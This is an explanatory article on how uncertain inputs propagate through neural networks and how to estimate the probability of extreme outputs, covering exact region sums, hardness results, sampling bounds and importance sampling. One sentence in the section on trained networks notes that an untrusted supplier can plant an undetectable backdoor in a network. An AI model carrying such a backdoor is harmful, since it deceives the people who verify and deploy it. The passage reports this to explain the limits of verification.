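# How uncertain inputs spread through a neural network, and how to estimate the probability of extreme outputs

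## What does it mean to put a distribution through a neural network, and what is tail risk?

Uncertainty propagation through a neural network means working out how the network's outputs vary when its inputs vary at random. A trained network is a fixed function, so the same input always produces the same output, but the inputs themselves can be uncertain. A camera adds noise to its picture, a radar's distance reading can be off by a few metres, and a bank cannot know in advance who will apply for its next loan. Describing these inputs with a probability distribution gives the outputs a distribution too. Tail risk concerns the far end of that output distribution, meaning how often the network produces extreme or dangerous outputs and how extreme they get. This matters most where a rare failure does far more harm than an ordinary error, as in collision avoidance for aircraft or in medical diagnosis.

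### From random inputs to a distribution of outputs

The usual test case is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each layer multiplies its incoming list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and applies an activation function to every resulting number separately. Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, write a network with $H$ hidden layers as

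$$r_1=\phi(W_1x+b_1),\qquad r_i=\phi(W_ir_{i-1}+b_i),\qquad y=W_{H+1}r_H+b_{H+1},$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $\phi$ the activation function, and the $W$s and $b$s are the weights and biases. Training chooses the weights and biases. After that they stay put, and $f$ can stand for the finished function from $x$ to $y$.

A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a small example from *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), the first weighted sums turn the input (1, 0) into (5, −1), ReLU turns that into (5, 0), and a last weighted sum gives −5. Each unit either passes its number through or outputs zero, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its output changes linearly with its input as long as no unit switches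 between the two.

Now let the input be random. Write $X$ for it, $p(x)$ for its probability density (the input distribution), and $Y=f(X)$ for the output. The most complete description of $Y$ is its cumulative distribution function, or CDF, which gives the probability that the output is at most $y$, for every level $y$. Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, express it as an integral over the inputs:

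$$F_Y(y)=P(f(X)\le y)=\int_{\{x:\,f(x)\le y\}}p(x)\,dx.$$

The formula adds up the probability of every input whose output is at most $y$. The integral is difficult because, for all but the smallest networks, this set of inputs is a jumble of pieces in a high-dimensional space.

A network with two inputs is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

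The two inputs are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), and an output above 4 counts as a failure. Written as an MLP, the function has one hidden layer, no biases, and weights that are all 0 or 1. Even in this simple case, the output distribution is far from normal. Both inputs are negative a quarter of the time, and the output is then exactly zero, so the CDF jumps from 0 to 0.25 at zero and rises smoothly from there.

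### Random inputs, random weights, random answers

Randomness can also enter a neural network through its weights, and most of the literature on "uncertainty in deep learning" is about this case. In a Bayesian neural network, the training data determine a probability distribution over the weights. The spread of the network's predictions for a given input reflects uncertainty about the model, that is, how many different networks would have fitted the data about equally well. Even a network with no uncertainty in its weights can have a dangerous output distribution if its inputs are noisy.

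Adams and Venturi put both kinds into one formula, integrating over the input $x$ and the weights $\theta$ together:

$$p(y)=\int\!\!\int\delta\big(y-F_\theta(x)\big)\,p(x,\theta)\,dx\,d\theta.$$

The Dirac delta $\delta$ means that the input and weights fully determine the output. The formula reduces to the standard Bayesian prediction when $x$ is fixed and $\theta$ varies, and it gives the output distribution, as in the previous formulas, when $\theta$ is fixed and $x$ varies. Adams and Venturi need the random input because they run their networks in a loop to forecast a changing system. The output distribution at one time step is the input distribution at the next, so an error in it carries forward.

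The two problems also differ greatly in size. ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark, is a set of 45 small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, with about 13,300 weights and biases in total. A distribution over five numbers is much easier to handle than one over 13,300, and Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, give this as the reason they can offer guarantees for fixed weights at practical speed.

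The answer can also be random. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually draws one at random, so the same prompt and weights can produce different replies. Treating the random draws as additional inputs makes the function fixed again, but adds one random input for every piece of text in the reply.

### How probable is failure, and does any failure exist?

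Research on the reliability of neural networks has mostly dealt with the worst case. It centers on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the network's answer changes. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, sorts this work by the question it answers: whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input, how large that distance can grow before one appears, or which example within it does the most damage. Zhao contrasts these with the statistical question of how likely the network is to fail under a perturbation drawn at random from a stated distribution.

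Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) gave that question its usual form in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They define a function $s(x)$ that is zero or positive exactly when the network violates the property of interest. For a classifier, $s$ can be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. The failure probability is then

$$P(s(X)\ge 0)=\int \mathbf 1\{s(x)\ge 0\}\,p(x)\,dx,$$

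where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals one for failing inputs and zero for the rest. A value of exactly zero corresponds to a network that passes worst-case verification (apart from failures so thinly scattered that they have no volume). Some later work, such as *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), reports one minus this number and calls it probabilistic robustness.

The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. In the two-input example, suppose a verifier checks the square in which both inputs lie between −2.1 and 2.1. It reports "unsafe" because the output reaches 4.2 at one corner, yet a random input lands in the failing part of that corner only about 5 times in 100,000. If we shrink the square to ±1.9, the verifier reports "safe" because the output can no longer exceed 3.8. But the normally distributed inputs fall outside this smaller square 11% of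 the time, and all of the network's failures occur there.

In high dimensions, the gap between random and aimed disturbances becomes extreme. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through the example of a linear classifier for small colour images with 3,072 numbers each. When random noise with standard deviation 0.1 is added to every number, the classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies. The classifier's boundary is a plane, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane can push an image across. That part has standard deviation 0.1 however many numbers the image contains, so a 1% error rate means the plane is 2.33 standard deviations away, a distance of 0.23. The whole noise vector has a typical length of $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx5.54$. A random disturbance of that length is therefore harmless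 99% of the time, while a disturbance less than a twentieth as long always causes an error if it is aimed straight at the plane.

Real image classifiers behave much like this linear model. For one photograph of a panda, Ford and colleagues found that noise with a typical length of about 31 made a network answer "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of cases, whereas a deliberate search found a misclassified image at a distance of 0.024. A security engineer would consider that network broken, but someone worried only about sensor noise at the tested strength would look at the 0.1% error rate and might accept it.

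A worst-case check can also give the same result for networks that fail at very different rates. One of the ACAS Xu safety properties requires that the network not give "clear of conflict" the highest score when the intruder is distant and much slower. According to Marzari and colleagues, 34 of the 45 networks violate this property for at least one input. A yes-or-no verifier returns the same answer for all 34, so it cannot rank them. Boetius and colleagues list exact violation rates for three of these networks, with inputs distributed uniformly over the region that the property covers. The rates are 0.15%, 1.43% and 2.20%, so the worst network fails almost fifteen times as often as the best. Webb and colleagues make the same point with a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody will train one that never makes errors, so finding that some error exists does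 not help a manufacturer decide whether to deploy it.

Whether to ask about the worst case or the probability of failure depends on what produces the inputs. An attacker searches for failing inputs rather than drawing from $p(x)$, so their rarity gives no protection if he can find them. Zhao therefore assigns worst-case analysis to security, and failure probabilities to reliability in benign settings, where a small error rate is tolerable. The probabilistic answer requires an additional assumption, the input distribution, and a wrong one can make the result wrong. But a worst-case answer depends on the choice of region, as the two squares show, and real inputs may fall outside it.

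### Tail probability, value at risk and conditional value at risk

Three quantities summarise the tail of an output distribution. Take large outputs to be the bad ones. The tail probability is the chance of passing a threshold $t$:

$$P(Y>t)=1-F_Y(t).$$

More generally it is the chance of landing in whatever region counts as failure, as in the integral of Webb and colleagues.

Value at risk (VaR) turns this around: it starts from a probability and returns a level. For a small tail probability $\alpha$, *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) has the definition

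$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Y)=\inf\{t:\;P(Y\le t)\ge 1-\alpha\},$$

the lowest level that the output exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. The term comes from finance, where people usually quote the confidence level $1-\alpha$ instead, so that "99% VaR" means $\alpha=0.01$.

VaR marks where the tail begins and carries no information about what lies beyond. Every output above it could become ten times larger without moving it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) fills that gap by averaging over the tail:

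$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Y)=E\big[\,Y\mid Y\ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Y)\,\big].$$

CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value at risk or superquantile. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out that CVaR ranges from the average of all outputs at $\alpha=1$ to the worst case, the largest possible output, as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) argue in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that CVaR's drawback is its dependence on the part of the distribution that is hardest to model. VaR estimates are statistically steadier because extreme outcomes do not affect them.

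The conditional average must be adjusted when the distribution has lumps, which are single values with positive probability. Sarykalin and colleagues illustrate this with six equally likely losses and a confidence level of 7/12. The tail then holds 5/12 of the probability, made up of all the probability of the two largest losses and half that of the third largest. CVaR therefore averages these three losses with weights 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. ReLU networks can produce such lumps, like the one at zero in the two-input example.

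There is also a formula that copes with lumps and does not require VaR in advance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved it for distributions without lumps, and it holds in general:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Y)=\min_t\Big\{t+\tfrac1\alpha\,E\big[\max(Y-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The minimum falls at $t=\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Y)$, so one minimisation yields both numbers.

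The CDF of the two-input example has a closed formula, so its tail risk can be calculated exactly. The output exceeds 4 with probability 0.00237, or about one input in 420. The 99% VaR is 3.31 and the 99% CVaR is 3.78. The VaR is below 4 because the output exceeds 4 less than 1% of the time. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives the same CVaR. The amount by which the output exceeds 3.31, counted as zero when it does not, averages 0.0047, and 3.31 + 0.0047/0.01 = 3.78.

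### Why the mean and variance are not enough

The mean and variance of the output are enough to calculate its tail risk if the output is normally distributed. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formulas then put the 99% VaR 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the 99% CVaR 2.67 above it. For other distributions, the mean and variance alone are not enough, because they are averages over all outputs and rare outputs contribute little to them. In the two-input example, the mean is 0.80 and the variance is 0.68, and failures account for less than 5% of that variance. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result, limits how much probability can lie a given distance above the mean when only the mean and variance are known. Here it allows any failure probability from zero to about 6%, and the true value is 0.24%. Narrowing that range requires more information about the shape of the distribution, which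 has to come from the network itself.

Four families of methods aim to find the probability of extreme outputs. Exact calculation follows the probability density through the layers. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) does this by building the output density from a chain of transitions between one layer and the next. Sampling runs the network on random inputs and counts the failures, and Webb and colleagues add a scheme for estimating failures too rare for ordinary random sampling to find. Layer-by-layer approximation replaces the true distribution inside the network with a simpler one, often a Gaussian, and passes it to the next layer. Guaranteed-bound methods prove that the probability lies between two limits instead of giving a single estimate. Boetius and colleagues do this by dividing the input space into ever smaller boxes and adding up the probability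 of those they can prove safe or unsafe.

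## Can the output distribution be computed exactly?

The output distribution can be computed exactly for a small ReLU network with only a few random inputs. The calculation divides the input space into pieces on which the network is linear, finds the probability of failure on each piece, and adds up these probabilities. But the number of pieces can grow extremely fast with the size of the network, and results from complexity theory make it very unlikely that any method can avoid such rapid growth in computation for every network.

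### Adding up the linear regions

Once we fix which ReLU units are on (passing their numbers through) and which are off (outputting zero), the whole network collapses into one weighted sum plus a constant. The inputs that share an on-off pattern form a convex region with flat sides, a polytope. On region $C_j$ the network computes $c_j+v_j\cdot x$, where the constants $c_j$ and $v_j$ differ from region to region. The regions overlap only at their borders, so the tail probability is a sum:

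$$P(f(X)>t)=\sum_j\int_{\{x\in C_j:\;c_j+v_j\cdot x>t\}}p(x)\,dx.$$

The two-input example has two hidden units and therefore four on-off patterns, one for each quadrant of the plane.

| Quadrant | Output there | Probability of landing there with an output above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs negative | 0 | 0 |
| Only $x_1$ positive | $x_1$ | 0.000016 |
| Only $x_2$ positive | $x_2$ | 0.000016 |
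| Both inputs positive | $x_1+x_2$ | 0.002333 |
| Total | | 0.002365 |

In the second row, $x_1$ has to exceed 4, which has probability 0.0000317, while $x_2$ is negative, which has probability one half. The fourth row takes a little geometry. The points with $|x_1|+|x_2|\le 4$ form a square standing on one corner. Two independent standard normal variables have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so we can turn the square by 45 degrees without changing its probability. Both inputs then have to lie within $4/\sqrt2\approx2.83$ of zero, which happens with probability 0.9907. A quarter of the remaining 0.0093 belongs to the quadrant where both inputs are positive. The same argument works for any level $y\ge0$ and gives the whole CDF, with $\Phi$ for the standard normal CDF:

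$$F_Y(y)=\tfrac14+\big[\Phi(y)-\tfrac12\big]+\tfrac14\big[2\Phi(y/\sqrt2)-1\big]^2.$$

Almost 99% of the failures come from the last quadrant. A failure usually comes from two fairly large inputs, around 2 each, and rarely from a single extreme one.

Kofnov and colleagues turned the sum over regions into a general algorithm. They assume that the input density is zero outside a box and that the box can be split into simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts), with a polynomial density on each. The algorithm also cuts every region into simplices, then uses an exact formula to integrate the polynomial over each one. They tested it on a network with three layers of 12 units that classifies iris flowers from two measurements, and the exact CDF agreed almost perfectly with simulation. A Gaussian density has to be approximated first, because it is not a polynomial and extends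 beyond any box.

Their experiments stop at three random inputs. The number of regions can grow as fast as the width of the network raised to the power of inputs times layers. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, this upper bound is $50^{30}$, or about $10^{51}$. A particular network may have far fewer regions, but *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that counting them is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer.

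### An exact formula for the density

There is also a formula for the output density that never mentions regions. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* derives it for leaky ReLU, a variant that multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. Each layer's values depend only on those of the layer before, so the joint density of everything in the network is a product of transitions:

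$$p(y,r_H,\dots,r_1,x)=p(y\mid r_H)\,p(r_H\mid r_{H-1})\cdots p(r_1\mid x)\,p(x).$$

The layers are deterministic, so every transition is a Dirac delta, for example $p(r_i\mid r_{i-1})=\delta\big(r_i-\phi(W_ir_{i-1}+b_i)\big)$. Integrating over all the hidden values leaves one delta that links output to input. Writing that delta as a Fourier integral gives, for $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs,

$$p(y)=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^m}\int_{\mathbb R^m}\int_{\mathbb R^n}e^{\,i\,a\cdot[\,y-f(x)\,]}\,p(x)\,dx\,da.$$

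This formula is exact at any depth, but it hardly helps with the computation because the exponent contains the entire network. Solving the inner integral by hand requires a simple expression for $f$, which exists only within each region, so we would again have to sum over regions. Integrating numerically with 100 grid points per input takes $10^{10}$ network evaluations for five inputs, and the integrand oscillates faster as $a$ grows.

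The paper therefore replaces the network with its linear approximation at the average input. Adams and Venturi note that the approximation is exact as long as no unit switches on or off. Tail events usually involve inputs far from the average, where units have switched. If we lower the mean of both inputs in the two-input example to −1, both units are off at the average input. The linear approximation is then the constant zero and predicts no failures, although the true failure probability is about 11 in a million.

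### Why no convenient family of distributions survives a layer

Much of this work would be unnecessary if the distribution kept a simple form through the network. Weighted sums turn Gaussians into Gaussians, so in a purely linear network we would only have to update a mean and a covariance matrix. But a single ReLU applied to a standard normal input moves half of the probability to exactly zero, so the output is no longer Gaussian. A richer family of distributions might still work if it included these point masses and whatever the next layer turns them into, while needing only a fixed number of parameters.

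Macdonald and Wäldchen (2021), in *A Complete Characterisation of ReLU-Invariant Distributions*, proved that this hope fails in every useful case. They consider distributions over lists of $d$ numbers that vary continuously with $n$ parameters. Such a family is ReLU-invariant if every layer $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$, for any $d\times d$ weight matrix and any biases, turns each member of the family into another member. Every ReLU-invariant family must then fall under at least one of these exceptions:

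- $d=1$, so that each layer has a single unit.
- Every distribution in the family puts all its probability on finitely many points.
- The parametrisation is not locally Lipschitz continuous, which means that no fixed limit, even locally, holds for how far the distribution moves per unit of change in the parameters.

They also constructed an example of each exception. The second exception, a finite set of points, is in effect Monte Carlo sampling. The third uses constructions similar to space-filling curves, which encode many numbers in a few and can't be used for calculation in practice.

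The proof works by counting dimensions. Layers can flatten a distribution onto a line and then bend the line into a chain of straight segments of any lengths. If the original distribution covers infinitely many points, the chain can have any number of segments, so it can have more free lengths than the family has parameters. This gives the contradiction, because a Lipschitz map cannot produce a higher-dimensional set from a lower-dimensional one.

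Methods that pass a Gaussian from layer to layer therefore have to approximate the true distribution with a Gaussian after each layer. Macdonald and Wäldchen point out that nothing guarantees the accuracy after several layers. The theorem does not give the size of the error for any particular network, and the error may be small. It also does not rule out exact descriptions that grow with the network, such as the list of linear regions.

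### Characteristic functions

In *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions*, Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) represent a random variable by its characteristic function $\varphi_X(t)=E[e^{itX}]$, the Fourier transform of its density. This function determines the distribution completely, so they don't have to choose a family of distributions. It exists even for the Cauchy distribution, which has such heavy tails that its mean and variance are undefined.

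Both halves of a layer have an exact rule. For the weighted sum, it is

$$\varphi_{Wx+b}(t)=e^{\,i\,t\cdot b}\,\varphi_x(W^{\top}t),$$

and for a ReLU applied to a single number,

$$\varphi_{\mathrm{ReLU}(X)}(t)=\tfrac12\big[1+\varphi_X(t)\big]+\tfrac i2\big[\mathcal H(\varphi_X)(t)-\mathcal H(\varphi_X)(0)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the Hilbert transform, an integral that weights the function's values by the inverse of their distance from $t$. After the last layer, an inversion formula recovers the CDF.

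The ReLU rule handles one unit at a time, but the next weighted sum needs the joint characteristic function of all units. Storing that function for ten units, with $10^4$ grid points per unit, would take $10^{40}$ numbers. Pilipovsky and colleagues instead multiply the units' separate functions together when they compute the output. This is correct only if the units are independent, and units that share inputs generally are not.

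The two-input example meets the condition because each unit has its own input. Suppose instead that both units share one standard normal input $x$, and the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$. Each unit has the same distribution as before, so multiplying the functions again gives a failure probability of 0.00237. The true value is 0.000063, about 37 times lower. If both units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the product is still 0.00237, but the true value is 0.023, almost ten times higher. The error can therefore go in either direction, and it can't be detected from the units' separate distributions.

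The method also introduces numerical error. Pilipovsky and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on random networks with two Cauchy inputs and ten hidden units, and compared the results with 10,000 samples per network. The average error in the estimated probability was between 0.02 and 0.10, depending on the settings. In one trial, the method put the probability of a safe output at 23.6% when it was really 27.9%. They attribute the error to the numerical Hilbert transform, which is inaccurate when the CDF has jumps, and a ReLU creates a jump at zero. Reducing the transform's step size from 0.5 to 0.1 did not reduce the average error, so dependence between units may also contribute. Even an error of 0.02 is far too large for measuring a failure probability of 0.002.

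### How a failure probability can count the solutions of a formula

These methods all struggle as networks grow, and there is a common reason: a neural network can compute logical formulas. Take three variables that are each true or false, and the formula

$$(a\ \text{or}\ b\ \text{or}\ c)\ \text{and}\ (\text{not }a\ \text{or not }b\ \text{or not }c).$$

Each bracket is a clause, and a solution is an assignment of true and false that satisfies every clause. Marzari and colleagues use a standard translation of such formulas into ReLU networks:

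1. Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not $a$" becomes $1-a$.
2. For each clause, add up its three terms to get $s$ and compute $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s)$. The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is.
3. Add up the clause values. The output equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them.

Now suppose each input is a fair coin flip, and define failure as an output equal to the number of clauses. In this example the output is 2 for six of the eight assignments (all except all-true and all-false), so the failure probability is 6/8. The number of solutions is the failure probability times the number of assignments, which is $2^n$ for a formula with $n$ variables.

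An algorithm that computed this probability exactly and quickly for every network would therefore also count the solutions of every formula quickly. Deciding whether a formula has any solution is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Counting the solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, and is #P-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for counting problems. Marzari and colleagues conclude that counting a network's unsafe inputs is also #P-complete.

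For the same network, the average and variance of the output are easy to compute, and only the tail is hard. A clause with three different variables is true for seven of the eight combinations of their values, so the average is 7/8 of the number of clauses, here 1.75. Computing the variance only requires considering each pair of clauses.

The argument also works for continuous inputs, but the translation into a network has to change. The network above outputs 2 at $a=b=c=\tfrac12$, which is not a true-or-false assignment. Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2025), in *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard*, solve this with ramps that stay at zero up to ½ and then climb to 1. Their network takes inputs between 0 and 1 and gives a positive output only if rounding every input to 0 or 1 yields a solution. Around each solution there is a small cube of side $\eta<\tfrac12$ on which the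 output is exactly 1. If the inputs are uniformly distributed and $\eta$ is close enough to ½, the number of solutions is again the probability of an output of 1 times $2^n$, rounded to the nearest integer.

A network with few inputs can also be hard to analyse. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) encodes a list of true/false values as a single number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. "True, false" becomes $\tfrac14+\tfrac3{16}=0.4375$. The gap between the two digits gives a ReLU network room to change its answer, since it is continuous and cannot jump at a single point. A deep network then reads the digits one by one. The paper proves that deciding whether any input between 0 and 1 produces a given output is NP-complete even with four units per layer. With one unit per layer, the problem is easy. Counting such inputs is #P-complete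 at three units per layer if the input must be a valid code, and the case of arbitrary real inputs remains open.

Monte Carlo error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. Feischl and colleagues also proved that no algorithm, even one that reads all the weights, can guarantee a faster rate for the average output of every network with three hidden layers. The proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that trying every assignment is essentially the best way to solve logical formulas with long clauses. Networks with one hidden layer are an exception, and they give fast algorithms for averaging the outputs of these networks.

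### Are trained networks as hard as the worst case?

The hardness results rule out an algorithm that is fast on every network, if the usual conjectures of complexity theory hold. They do not show that a network trained to steer an aircraft is hard to analyse. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, notes that even problems harder than NP-complete ones may have easy instances. Training is also not designed to encode logical puzzles in a network.

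Exact methods have finished on some networks and timed out on others. Marzari and colleagues tested an exact counter that keeps halving boxes of inputs until each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, it took between three and four hours. With five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours, and it also ran out of time on ACAS Xu. Boetius and colleagues report exact violation rates for three ACAS Xu networks, so the timeouts are partly due to the algorithm. Splitting the input space can also give guaranteed bounds long before it gives an exact answer.

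Wurm reports a result by Soltanalian that adding a little random noise to every weight of a hard network does not make exact verification fast on average, again under a standard conjecture. This suggests that the hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights. The result starts from networks built to be hard, so it does not show whether trained networks are hard to verify. An untrusted supplier, however, may make a network hard to verify on purpose. Wurm cites a proof by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

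The difficulty also depends on how small a probability we need to estimate. Ten thousand random samples estimate any network's failure probability to within about one percentage point, which is sometimes accurate enough. But a formula with 50 variables and a single solution gives a network that fails with probability $2^{-50}$, or about $10^{-15}$. To tell that network apart from one that never fails, we have to decide whether the formula has a solution.

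## How can sampling measure events that almost never appear in samples?

Sampling can measure a rare failure if the samples come from a distribution other than the input distribution. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes failure common, then corrects the estimate for the change. Multilevel splitting moves samples towards the failures through a series of less rare events. Both need far fewer network evaluations than plain Monte Carlo sampling, but can miss a whole region of failures without any sign of it in the result.

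### The error of plain sampling

Monte Carlo sampling runs the network on $N$ random inputs and reports the fraction that fail. Each input contributes a 1 with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise, so a single contribution has variance $p(1-p)$ and the average of $N$ independent ones has variance $p(1-p)/N$. Dividing the standard deviation by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

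The two-input example fails with probability 0.00237, so estimating that probability with a relative error of 10% takes about 42,000 samples, of which about 100 fail. When the failure probability $p$ is small, the relative error is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of failures, so an error of 10% always takes about 100 failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule, that a probability of $10^{-r}$ needs $10^{r+2}$ samples, which is 100 billion samples for a probability of one in a billion.

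The formula does not contain the number of inputs or the size of the network, so plain sampling works on networks that no exact method can handle. Size only affects how much computation each sample takes. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour to run 5 million samples through an image classifier with 2 million parameters. At that speed, 100 billion samples would take more than two years.

### Guarantees from samples

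If the failure probability is $p$, the chance that none of $N$ samples fails is $(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}$, which drops below 5% once $pN$ exceeds 3. Observing no failures in $N$ samples therefore gives a 95% upper limit on $p$ of about $3/N$. In the two-input example, 1,000 samples have a 9% chance of containing no failures. The upper limit would then be 0.3%, which is still above the true value of 0.24%. Showing with the same confidence that a failure probability is below one in a billion takes 3 billion samples without a failure.

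The same reasoning works when some samples fail. The 95% limit rises to about $4.7/N$ after one failure and $6.3/N$ after two. Statisticians call these Clopper–Pearson limits, and they hold for any number of samples. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses them to derive a guarantee about a classifier from how often it gives each answer under random noise, and warns that the raw frequencies may overstate how much disturbance the classifier can withstand.

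The SaVer toolbox, which Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) describe in *SAVER*, offers two other guarantees. One uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which covers the whole CDF at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sampled CDF is within $\epsilon$ of the true one at every level, provided that

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

The other, scenario optimisation, enlarges or shrinks the safe region until it just contains every sampled output. The new region then holds at least $1-\Delta$ of the probability, with confidence $1-\delta$, if

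$$N\ge\frac1\Delta\cdot\frac{e}{e-1}\Big(\ln\frac1\delta+1\Big).$$

The toolbox's three demonstrations all use 99.9% confidence.

| System | Required probability of a safe output | Samples for DKW | Samples for scenario optimisation | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network with four Cauchy inputs | 99.9% | 3,800,452 | 12,510 | Yes |
| Classifier shown a noisy handwritten 7 | 99% | 38,005 | 1,251 | No |
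| Aircraft that taxis by camera | 90% | 381 | 126 | No |

DKW needs many samples in the tail because it limits the absolute error. Getting within 10% of the failure probability in the two-input example at this confidence takes 68 million samples with DKW, but about 460,000 by counting failures. The demonstrations need fewer samples because they use a loose tolerance, with $\epsilon$ equal to the permitted failure probability each time. A measured 90% in the taxiing test would therefore guarantee only 80%. The scenario formula is also conservative, because it covers problems with several adjustable quantities. With only one, the zero-failure argument gives the 99.9% guarantee after 6,905 samples without a failure, instead of 12,510.

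### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the inputs from another distribution $q$, the proposal, and gives each failure a weight:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1\{x_i\text{ fails}\},\qquad x_i\sim q.$$

A failing input that the proposal distribution produces ten times as often as the true input distribution counts as a tenth of a failure. With this weighting, the estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every failing input, but its variance depends heavily on which proposal is used.

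In the two-input example, the most probable failing input lies at (2, 2). If we shift the mean of the inputs there and leave their variance alone, the weight is

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\exp(4-2x_1-2x_2).$$

About half of the samples now fail. A failure at the edge of the failure region, where $x_1+x_2=4$, has weight $e^{-4}\approx0.018$. The squared relative error is about $4.1/N$, compared with $422/N$ for plain sampling, so a relative error of 10% takes about 410 samples instead of 42,000.

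The best possible proposal is the input distribution restricted to the failures. Every weight would then equal $p$, so one sample would give the exact answer. But as Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026) point out in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, computing those weights requires already knowing $p$. Practical methods therefore try to approximate this proposal.

If the proposal rarely samples part of the failure region, inputs from that part get very large weights. The input (4.1, −3) also fails, because ReLU sets the −3 to zero, and its weight is about 6, or 330 times the weight at (2, 2). Failures with $x_1+x_2$ below 4 make up 1% of the failure probability but contribute about a fifth of the average squared weight, so a few such samples can dominate an estimate. Defensive sampling limits the weights by drawing a fixed share of the inputs from the original distribution.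 If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies this technique to the error rates of language models.

*Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) uses a neural network to calculate whether a slope with randomly varying soil strength will fail. One failure in 1,000 plain samples gave an interval of 0.018% to 0.56% for the failure probability, with the upper end about 30 times the lower. Importance sampling narrowed the interval to between 0.065% and 0.12% with only 300 samples.

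### The most probable failure point

Structural engineers had a way of finding a good proposal long before anyone applied it to neural networks. They first transform the inputs into independent standard normal variables. The density then falls with distance from the origin, so the most probable failing input, called the design point, is simply the nearest one. The first-order reliability method (FORM) replaces the boundary of the failure region with a flat surface through that point. If the design point is at distance $\beta$, the estimate is

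$$P(\text{failure})\approx\Phi(-\beta).$$

For the two-input example, $\beta=\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\approx2.83$ and the estimate is 0.0023. This is only 1% too low, and the error comes from leaving out the failures near the axes where $x_1+x_2$ is below 4. Finding the design point requires an optimisation but no random samples.

The second-order method (SORM) also accounts for how the boundary curves near the design point. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) describes it as more accurate for strongly nonlinear boundaries but requiring more computation, because it needs second derivatives. SORM adds little for a ReLU network with normally distributed inputs, since the network's second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The boundary bends only at corners, and derivatives at the design point can't show where a more distant corner is or how sharply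 it bends.

Both methods give badly wrong estimates when there is a second failure region. Suppose the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)=|x_1+x_2|$, and failure again means an output above 4. The network fails equally often around (2, 2) and (−2, −2). If the search finds only (2, 2), the FORM estimate is 0.0023, half the true value of 0.0047.

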